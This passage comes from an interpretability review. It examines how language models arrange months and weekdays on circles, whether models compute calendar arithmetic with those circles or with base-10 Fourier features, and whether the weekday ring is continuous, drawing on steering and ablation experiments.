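The proofs cover only word embeddings, and the match with Gemma has been observed but not proved. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a possible link by reporting that, in real language models, the average behavior of attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics.

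### When interference helps

Twelve directions in one plane are far from perpendicular, which seems wasteful in the original model of superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain why a network might still store words this way. They used the same kind of autoencoder as Elhage and colleagues, which rebuilds the strength fᵢ of feature i as

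ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, bᵢ is an offset, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference. If features are rare and independent, it is noise for the offset and the ReLU to remove. If features are correlated, the other features carry information about feature i, and the interference can help to rebuild it.

If two words always appear together, a hidden state with only one number can store both. Each word gets a weight of about 0.71. When both are present, each word's own term contributes 0.5 to its recovered strength and interference from the other word contributes another 0.5, so both strengths are recovered as 1. Storing the words separately would take two dimensions and twice the total squared weight. But if one word ever occurs alone, both strengths are recovered as 0.5.

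In general, filtering out interference requires a total squared weight of about one per feature, whereas sharing directions requires only about one per dimension. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favors sharing.

Elhage and colleagues had already seen part of this in their networks, which kept correlated features at right angles when there was room, put them side by side when there wasn't, and merged them into one principal component when space was even tighter. Merging made the two features of a pair indistinguishable. But in ordinary text, a few components capture much of the variation of many words, so words can share those components and still have different vectors.

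Prieto and colleagues first tested an autoencoder on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Whether the same data formed a circle therefore depended on how much the network had to compress them.

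The next experiment used real text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. An autoencoder with 1,000 hidden dimensions placed the twelve months on a circle, and so did principal component analysis of the raw word data, without a network. A decoder without a ReLU could recover which months were present with an R² of 0.98, although none of the month directions were perpendicular. Each word has a single direction by construction, so this circle consists of twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

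The direction for "Christmas" was close to the direction for "December". When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructed it at a strength of 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the held-out samples that contained the word, interference from other words improved the reconstruction. If a text mentioned all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly canceled, so the autoencoder did not produce a false positive.

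As the hidden layer grew, the month circle disappeared, while the rarer Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer. A second set of autoencoders, trained on web pages, placed the weekdays on a circle. A small two-layer transformer also placed the months on a circle, but its task was to list the words it had seen so far, and predicting the next word may favor different arrangements.

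### Distances along a bent loop

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. For the dates of the year, the distance can be the number of days from one date to another, counted the shorter way around the year. The paper's first hypothesis is that each value corresponds to one point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and that nearby values have nearby points. If so, a cyclic concept must form a closed loop, though the loop may bend.

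Their second hypothesis is that the cosine similarity of two points is approximately 1 − cd², for some constant c, when the distance d between the points' values is small. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which here is about 2cd². A small step of d in the concept therefore moves the representation by about √(2c) × d. Because these small steps add up, length along the loop is proportional to distance in the concept, however much the loop bends.

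One test of this used dates and an OpenAI model that turns a text into 3,072 numbers. These were reduced to a few principal components, and distances along the loop were estimated by adding up steps between neighboring points. The estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance. Colors formed a loop in the order of the color wheel, but the match in distance was weak.

In the GPT-2 year cluster that Engels and colleagues found, the years were almost perfectly ordered but unevenly spaced, with recent years further apart. Modell and colleagues got a correlation of 0.99 after replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. They chose this scale after even spacing failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The logarithmic scale also departs from strict translation symmetry, under which neighboring years would all be equally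 far apart in an embedding with enough dimensions.

Modell and colleagues also plotted the Mistral 7B day and month clusters in three dimensions. The loops that Engels and colleagues had shown as flat rings rose and fell along a third axis. Variation in intensity, which may give the GPT-2 weekday cluster its cone shape, does not explain this movement, because Modell and colleagues had scaled every vector to length one.

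### One shape with several explanations

All three groups trace the circle to the pattern of similarities among words or values. Modell and colleagues assume that similarity reflects distance and work out the resulting shape. Karkada and colleagues derive the similarities from word counts. Prieto and colleagues explain why a network that must compress its input would preserve those similarities.

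Modell and colleagues suggest that the bend is useful, because a curve that winds through more dimensions lets the next layer compute more functions of the date with a weighted sum. Karkada and colleagues instead attribute the bend to the next wave in the statistics, so it would appear whether or not anything used it. Both explanations could be true, but only the second predicts the shape of the bend from the text.

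Extra dimensions affect the circle differently in the word embedding and the autoencoder. Training a word embedding fits its dot products to the co-occurrence table, so adding dimensions improves the fit and the circle remains. Training the autoencoder rewards reconstructing each word separately, so the circle disappears once there are enough dimensions to do that. Language models are trained on a different objective, predicting the next token, so we can't infer from either result whether a wider language model would have a weaker month circle.

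Circles can also form without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers were correlated, yet the network's vectors for them formed circles. The network was 94% accurate with only the sine and cosine coordinates and 3% accurate without them. Prieto and colleagues call these coordinates value-coding, because the position along each one is a number the network uses in its computation. The month directions in their autoencoder are presence-coding, because the strength along each one indicates whether a word is present.

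Prieto and colleagues propose telling the two cases apart by checking whether an arrangement matches the correlations in the data. This works in their experiments because each network had only one possible source for its circle. A language model's circle has more than one possible source, since the model reads text in which the months have cyclic correlations and also has to answer questions about dates. A match with the correlations would explain how the circle could have formed, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses it.

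### Circles that nothing computes with

A circle in a language model's activations is not by itself evidence that the model computes with it. Months also form a circle in word embeddings, which perform no calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months but fails at calendar arithmetic.

Similarly, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that word embeddings and several kinds of language model all learn number features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10, but only some of them arrange the numbers so that a linear probe can read off the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. A repeating pattern is necessary for this but does not guarantee it.

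A model may still use a circle that comes from the statistics of its training text, since it could pick up the circle from word counts early in training and later learn to calculate with it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weekday circle to the training text but argues from interventions that such geometry is "not merely incidental". *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), by contrast, reports that Llama, a family of language models from Meta, answers questions about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition, even though it places weekdays and months on circles. A plot of the circle would look the same whether or not the model calculates with it, so only interventions can show whether it does.

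## Whether models compute with the circle

Small networks trained only to add around a cycle compute with circles, using a method called the clock. Engels and colleagues suspected that language models complete "Two days from Monday is" in a similar way. Their interventions showed that a model can get the day in the question from the weekday circle, but they did not show how the model does the addition. A later study of Llama 3.1 8B found that the model adds using other circles, whose periods suit ordinary decimal numbers.

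### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, the task that Prieto and colleagues later used. The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorized them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly too.

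The researchers worked out the method from the network's weights and activations. The network turns each number n into a point on a circle, (cos wn, sin wn), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far apart successive numbers lie. To add a and b, it adds their angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

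On an ordinary clock, three hours after ten is one. Ten lies at 300 degrees, with (cosine, sine) coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and three lies at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The addition identity for cosine gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the one for sine gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. The network needs no separate step to subtract 12, because 390 degrees and 30 degrees are the same direction.

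The network then gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. On a single circle, the numbers on either side of the answer score 99.8% of the maximum, so a little noise would cause errors. The network therefore uses five circles with different values of k, because numbers that are neighbors on one circle are usually far apart on the others. If the five circles had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the next whole number about −2.

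Interventions confirmed this account. The five circles correspond to ten directions in the output of the network's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Keeping only those ten directions halved the network's loss, and removing them made the network perform worse than random guessing.

A circle of inputs does not guarantee this method, though. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on remainders after division by 59. One with ordinary attention used the clock. Another, with attention fixed at a constant value, placed the numbers on circles too but then averaged the two points:

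½(Eₐ + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

For all pairs with the same sum, this average lies on one line through the center, so the network only has to identify the line. The method is called the pizza because the lines divide the disk into slices. It avoids multiplying the inputs, but it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the center and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. The network compensates by combining several circles. One circle gave 33% accuracy, and three gave 91%.

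The pizza's logits shrink as the inputs move apart, so the researchers could tell the two methods apart. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the second network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A fairly good fit to the clock formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the clock method. Similarly, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the clock's waves explained 81% of the variation in artificial pizza outputs.

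### Moving Monday to another point

Engels and colleagues tested language models on weekday and month arithmetic. The weekday prompts had the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with all seven days and durations of one to seven. The month prompts had the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", with all twelve months and durations of one to twelve. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right, and GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about as many as random guessing would.

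Mistral's wrong answers were mostly one step early, by a day in 13 of its 18 weekday errors and by a month in 17 of its 19 month errors. Llama's answer was Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 weekday errors, whatever the right answer was. Both models did very badly on similar problems written as bare arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". Scores also vary between studies. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) used a nearly identical weekday prompt and reports scores of 86% for a Llama model and 59% for Mistral.

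The intervention targeted the hidden state at the word "Monday" (or whichever day or month the prompt contained). The researchers first reduced the states at one layer to their five leading principal components. They then fitted a circular probe, which is a pair of weighted sums of those five numbers. For day number α, the probe should return the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

For months, 12 replaces 7.

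To change Monday into Thursday, the researchers set the probe's two coordinates to Thursday's point on an ideal circle, rather than copying anything from a run on a Thursday prompt. They replaced the rest of the state with its average over all the prompts, because other parts of the state might also encode the day and counteract the change. If the circle contains the information later layers need, the model should now complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday".

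They measured success by the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, averaged over 294 changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months. For comparison, they replaced the whole state with one from a prompt about the new day. In the early layers, changing only the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole state. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token.

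The intervention also worked without a probe designed to find circles. At layer 8 of Mistral, the researchers repeated it in the plane they had found by clustering dictionary elements, without day labels. The average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the usual probe, where a more negative number means a stronger effect. At other layers, though, the plane from the dictionary worked better. When the researchers applied both layer 8 probes at layer 6, the plane gave −2.32 and the usual probe gave 0.03, which is no effect.

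Finally, they moved the point across the whole plane instead of only around the ring. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 21 distances from the center and 100 angles, and recorded the model's preferred answer each time. They concluded from the resulting map that the angle encodes the day.

### What the plane is enough for

These experiments show that two coordinates are enough to specify which day the question is about. They do not show that the model normally relies on those two coordinates alone, and another comparison suggests that it doesn't. Replacing all five principal components while leaving the rest of the state unchanged usually had a weaker effect than setting the circle and averaging out the rest. The rest of the state probably still carried the original day, and later layers could use it.

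The experiments also do not show that the model adds by rotation. A later layer could identify the day from its position in the plane and then look up the answer in a memorized table. The map of angles also fits this lookup explanation. If a layer takes the dot product of the state with seven day directions and picks the day with the largest result, the plane divides into seven wedges, and the angle alone determines which day is picked. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) later tested whether the ring is continuous between the days.

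Engels and colleagues looked for a rotation at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The leading principal components showed no circle there, so they fitted the states with one set of terms for the starting day and another for the duration, subtracted the fit, and plotted what remained. At layer 25 of Mistral, the remainders formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. The researchers suggested that the late MLPs might be using something like the clock or pizza algorithm.

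It was reasonable to guess that the model computes with the circle, but the way people use weekdays in text could arrange the model's representations of the answers in a circle even if it computed them another way.

### Where Llama 3.1 8B does the sum

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B calculates answers to questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They asked similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. Offsets ran up to two full cycles. They also included plain sums of two numbers up to 100.

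The model's errors gave a first hint that it might not add months by rotating around the circle. If it did, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. With offsets of up to twelve months, the model correctly answered all 66 questions whose answer falls in the same year, but only 52 of the 78 that run past December. This hint is weak because Llama 3 8B had answered 77 of the equivalent 78 correctly with the earlier prompt, so the difficulty may be specific to one model version or one wording.

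To locate the calculation, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace by swapping it between two runs. They searched separately for the starting month, the offset and the answer. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping either input of the calendar and clock questions at the last token worked with 93 to 99% accuracy. Just after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. The answer could now be swapped instead, with 85% accuracy for months, 98% for weekdays, 94% for hours and 97% for plain sums. Most of the combining of the inputs therefore appears to happen in this MLP.

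The researchers then fitted circular probes at the last token and found no reliable weekday or month circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs. The circle was present throughout at the word for the starting day or month. But they searched for the answer circle only within the five leading principal components, and in Mistral it had emerged only after Engels and colleagues removed the effects of the day and duration. The search at layer 18 could have missed a circle that these effects obscured. Copying activations between tasks provides stronger evidence against rotation.

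### Six plus August is fourteen

If the model turns August into 8 and adds 6, then its state after layer 18 should contain 14, just as it does for "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the relevant subspaces from plain sums into calendar questions. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question should produce February, the month that 14 wraps around to. For all three kinds of question, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.

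In the reverse test, copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14. Two questions whose answer is September could produce different numbers, 9 for one and 21 for the other. Those sums would occupy the same point on a twelve-month circle, so the copied state must contain the sum before any wrap-around. The model often answered questions such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but 63% of the copies made from such failures contained the correct sum of 30 (or its equivalent). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

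The transfer produced the predicted number in just over 60% of cases, counting as successes those where the model preferred an answer with an extra hundred, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that calendar questions never involve hundreds, so the copied state may leave the hundreds digit undetermined.

Weekdays were a larger problem because the copied sums were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In another experiment, the results were most consistent when Saturday was 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers call this part of the evidence "messy" and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days. The base-10 account is therefore better supported for months and hours than for the weekday circle, the standard counterexample.

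### Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10

The sum also lies on circles. A Fourier feature places a number n on a circle of period T with the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), so numbers T apart share a point. Using only plain sums, Feucht and colleagues trained a pair of linear probes for each period from 1 to 150. The probes worked best for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Without further training, the probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 also showed the expected patterns on month, weekday and hour questions.

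Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the interpretability company that took part in the study, works through the example of 6 + 8:

- The remainders after division by 2 are 0 and 0, which add up to 0.
- The remainders after division by 5 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4.
- The remainders after division by 10 are 6 and 8, which add up to 14, or 4 after wrap-around.

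These remainders fit 14 but also 4, 24 and 34. Period 20 rules out 4 and 24, and period 50 separates 14 from 34. The larger circles could in principle identify the number on their own, but neighboring numbers lie close together on them, and the small circles help distinguish those neighbors.

For weekdays, only periods up to 10 overlapped strongly with the subspace that holds the answer. If Monday is 1, sums of 4 and 14 correspond to Thursday and Sunday, but they have the same position on all three of these small circles, so the model must use other information to distinguish them.

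To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers moved the point on each circle to the angle for a different sum. Changing the sum from 7 to 6 in "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all prompts, this usually produced the intended answer. But the researchers had to set the points at ten times their normal distance from the center, and even then it largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". At normal size, these features evidently do not override whatever else the later layers use, and Goodfire calls the resulting account "compelling, but incomplete".

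The period-2 feature needs only one dimension. For whole numbers, cos(πn) is 1 if n is even and −1 if n is odd, while sin(πn) is always zero, so the "circle" is just two points on a line. The model's weights are consistent with this, since the two neurons that handle parity write in almost exactly opposite directions. Periods 5 and 10 need two dimensions because their points lie at the corners of a pentagon and a decagon. The mechanism therefore combines an ordinary one-dimensional feature with several two-dimensional ones.

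### Twenty-eight shared neurons

The evidence from individual neurons does not depend on enlarged steering. Feucht and colleagues searched the layer 18 MLP for neurons whose output lies largely in the subspace that holds the answer to a plain sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of its neurons. The same search on the calendar and clock questions found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

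The researchers then zeroed either these 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the layer's MLP. The table gives the accuracy for offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Normal model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

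The 28 neurons matter for all four tasks, including weekdays, where the numbering is unclear. But accuracy without them stays well above chance, so the model has another way to answer some of the questions. The researchers chose the cutoff for the 28 by eye and think it excluded some neurons with long periods, since most of the additional errors in plain addition came from sums of two large numbers.

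The neurons fall into separate groups by period. Each neuron responds at regular intervals as the sum increases, and writes to the Fourier plane of the same period. A neuron in this MLP takes two weighted sums of the hidden state, applies a smooth relative of the ReLU to one of them, and multiplies the two, which lets it combine the starting hour and the offset directly. In one neuron, for example, one sum depends on whether the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other on whether the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. For hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between their two sums in this way.

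Several neurons together determine the result. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Each of the six neurons with period 5 adds a vector in the plane, and the sum of these vectors points roughly toward 2. When the researchers set only the two parity neurons to zero, the model gave more probability to the answers just before and after the correct one.

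Models may commonly reuse one mechanism for different kinds of question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that three other Llama models each use one arithmetic circuit for symbolic sums, code and word problems. Removing the circuit impaired arithmetic, and the circuit alone was enough to preserve it.

### Different circles at different stages

The two sets of interventions are compatible because they apply to different stages. Engels and colleagues changed the state at the word "Monday", before attention had copied the day to the last token. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model does the addition. The simplest account combining both results is that the calendar circle carries the starting day or month, the layer 18 MLP adds on the base-10 circles, and later layers put the answer back on a calendar circle.

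On this account, moving August to October's point on the month circle changes the answer because it changes the number that enters the addition. The model does not have to rotate anything around the circle. The circle would then causally affect the answer even though the addition happens elsewhere. This weakens the claim by Engels and colleagues that their circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, at least for the addition step.

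The account does not explain how August's position on the circle becomes the number 8, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February. They tested only questions that count forward, not questions that count backward, such as "what month is four months before July?"

In the base-10 mechanism, the features that do the adding are still mostly planes, and the neurons use the position within each plane as a number, so the mechanism still does not fit the one-dimensional account. These circles are value-coding, in Prieto and colleagues' terms. They are better evidence for two-dimensional units of computation than the calendar circles are, although steering had to be enlarged, which limits how much of the model's behavior they explain.

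It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond Llama 3.1 8B. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found suitable number features in both models from the earlier study, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each has a separate circle for each decimal digit, and moving a digit halfway around its circle often changed the number by the expected amount. Other work places numbers on a helix, which combines such circles with a straight line. But a model that has these features may not use them for calendar questions. Llama 3 8B hardly ever failed when a month question ran past December, so it either converts sums to months much more reliably than Llama 3.1 8B did in the later tests or uses a different method.

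## Whether the ring is continuous or seven separate points

The interventions on Mistral left open whether the model uses the exact angle on the weekday ring or only picks the nearest of seven days. If the ring is continuous, the feature is an angle, which takes two coordinates, and points between days should have meanings, such as Monday evening. Seven isolated points might instead be seven ordinary one-dimensional features, one per day, that happen to lie in a plane. Two sets of experiments in 2026 seemed to disagree. Steering Llama 3.1 8B near its output moved the predicted day smoothly around the ring, but steering it near its input changed the output in steps. The second set of experiments also searched for inputs that land between two days, and found that clock times, uncertainty and ordinary web text do not fill the gaps.

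### What could lie between Monday and Tuesday

A plot of the weekdays shows seven groups of points. Researchers join these groups to form a ring, so the arcs between neighboring days are interpolation until some input produces a point there.

Theories of why the circle forms don't settle whether it is continuous. Modell and colleagues predict a loop for a cyclic concept only if its values are continuous, and a concept with m separate values gives only m separate points. Their prediction for weekdays therefore depends on whether the concept is a list of seven names or a position within the 168 hours of the week. The word statistics that Karkada and colleagues studied produce a circle from twelve separate month names, with no continuous variable needed.

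Engels and colleagues' definition of an irreducible feature does not require continuity. A continuous ring would still help their case, because a continuous circle is further from being a mixture than a heptagon is. They described the days in their dictionary clusters as "mostly discontinuous", with groups at the corners of a heptagon and nothing between neighboring days.

Engels and colleagues then looked for points between the seven days. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", took the hidden state at the day's name in layer 30 of 32, and projected it onto the plane in which the plain day names form a circle. The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, but they judged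 this from a plot and did not try phrases unrelated to time.

### Smooth steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues treated the ring as a path to steer along. They asked Llama 3.1 8B all 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the state at the last token in layer 28 of 32. By then the model has finished its base-10 addition, so this ring represents the answer, not the starting day. They averaged the states for each answer to get seven centers. Then they fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, that closes into a loop and passes exactly through every center.

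They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The distance between two such lists p and q is

d = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖,

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The outputs formed a ring too. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday, so neighboring days have similar outputs.

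Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the same activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

In the steering test, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the state from one day's center to another's in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. When they steered along the curve, probability passed from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, but along a straight line it jumped between non-neighboring days, which they call "teleportation". They also added up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when they steered along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09.

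In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues picked a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found resembled the activation curve, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

These results are good evidence for steering along a curve, but weaker evidence about the gaps between days. For the weekday correlation, the researchers added four points between every pair of centers. There are 21 pairs, so 84 of the 91 points came from the splines and only seven from averages of real activations. Two closed curves that visit the same days in the same order at roughly even spacing will always give a high correlation. The output curve is also interpolated, and Goodfire's own page, *Manifold steering*, describes the outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle.

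The comparison with straight lines was also not quite even. The researchers replaced only the state's 64 leading principal components when steering along the curve, keeping the rest of the prompt's state, but replaced the entire state when steering along the straight line.

The choice of layer matters more. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept, but that leaves few layers between the intervention and the output. Suppose the seven days' directions are evenly spaced around a circle, and the model scores each day by the dot product of the state with that day's direction, with an exact match scoring 10. At Monday's point, Monday gets 96% of the probability among the seven days. A quarter of the way to Tuesday, Monday gets 87% and Tuesday 13%, and halfway, the two days are equally likely. Probability moves smoothly around this ring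 even if the model never produces a state between two days, so smooth steering near the output can't show that it does.

### Steps from layer 2

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, published in October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim fitted the same kind of spline but steered much earlier in the network. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the state at "Monday" in layer 2, and measured the effect at the final period. They avoided questions that ask for a day, because having to name one might force the output into seven categories. The seven weekday names received 74% of the probability at the answer to Wurgaft's questions, but 2% at the end of these sentences.

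To steer a sentence to a point σ(u) on the curve, they replaced its state a with

x = a + σ(u) − c,

where c is the center of the day named in the sentence. This moves the day and leaves the other information in the state alone.

They then moved around the ring in equal increments. The output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days, so a full circuit produced seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change. With Wurgaft's own questions, the output again changed in steps when they moved the day in the question at layer 2, and smoothly when they moved the answer at layer 28. The two groups' measurements are therefore compatible. The unevenness also grew from layer to layer, so it does not arise only when the model converts its final state into tokens.

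Gupta and colleagues next measured sensitivity without following a path. They used the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in a later state changes when each number in an earlier state changes slightly. The square root of the sum of its squared entries gives one overall sensitivity for each starting point. They estimated this at 56 angles and 17 distances from the center, out to 1.6 times the ring's radius. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, and the regions of low sensitivity stretched along the line from the center through each day.

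The strength of the pattern depends on the direction of the small change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days themselves, so a value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Toward or away from the center | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
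| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, moving along the ring has a far larger effect between days than at the days themselves. The difference is modest in other directions, and the map of spokes for Llama is based on a rise of about 12%. GPT-2 XL shows a weak effect along the ring and almost none in other directions.

The seven peaks could come from the seven weekday names in the vocabulary, because steering changes their logits a great deal even when the model is very unlikely to say any of them. Gupta and colleagues therefore removed 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output. The effect shrank substantially, but all seven peaks remained, so the names amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it. The tokens whose logits followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and their output directions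 were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random tokens' were.

The spline may also explain the high sensitivity. If real states between Monday and Tuesday exist but lie off the fitted curve, high sensitivity on the curve would show only that the researchers had drawn it in the wrong place. Gupta and colleagues reply that anyone who interprets or steers along a fitted curve faces the same problem. This is a fair warning about the method, but it doesn't settle whether a better curve exists.

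### Sensitivity as a sign of natural states

The staircase counts against a continuous ring only if low sensitivity marks the states that a model normally produces. This idea comes from experiments that blend two prompts. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) mixed the prompts' states after the first layer in varying proportions. The output stayed almost constant over wide regions and changed sharply at the boundaries between them. The regions seemed to match differences in meaning, and models with random weights had no such regions.

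Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, found that each additional layer between the change and the measurement flattens these regions and sharpens their boundaries. In GPT-2 Large, the effect vanished when they held MLP outputs constant, but holding attention constant made little difference. This explains why Llama's ring looks stepped from layer 2 and smooth from layer 28. The ring could still be continuous, since later layers might turn a gradual code into steps. However, some pairs of prompts gave nearly straight curves, so steps are not inevitable.

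Evidence on whether low sensitivity identifies real states is mixed. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial states from dictionary elements and found that they lack the flat surroundings of real ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, could not distinguish real states from statistically similar artificial ones by the sensitivity at a single point, but could by the sensitivity along the path between two states. Two real states usually have a peak of sensitivity between them, while two artificial ones tend to share a single region of low sensitivity. A classifier using the height of this peak scored between 0.938 and 0.996 across three models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

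By this standard, the peaks between weekdays are better evidence than the minima at the weekdays themselves. The peaks suggest that Monday and Tuesday are related like any two separate states from ordinary text. However, Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated relationship between very similar states, such as the same token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a continuous surface.

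A peak could also have another cause. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed early states in six models along directions for concepts such as gender and wealth. The models resisted small changes, but less along a single concept's direction than along a mixture of two. The researchers suggest that later layers correct random noise while letting real features through. If so, high sensitivity along the ring may partly mean that the direction carries information about the day, whether or not the states between days are meaningful.

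Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural states. They also did not run the test on a concept known to vary continuously, so there is no example of the result a continuous ring would give.

### Clock times, uncertainty and web text

The other experiments avoid this problem by looking for inputs that fall between days on the ring, and times of day are the obvious candidate. If the ring represented time continuously across the week, each hour would span about 2 degrees, and midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon on the same day.

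Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", with 22 clock times. Early times shifted the state toward the previous day and later times shifted it toward the next one, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all (99.8%) of the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane, mostly along a single direction at 88 degrees to it.

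An intervention tested whether even the small shift affects the hour Llama predicts. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's state up to halfway toward a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the direction that separates "late" from "early", with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. Llama therefore represents the time of day at the weekday token, but along a different direction from the one that leads to the next weekday.

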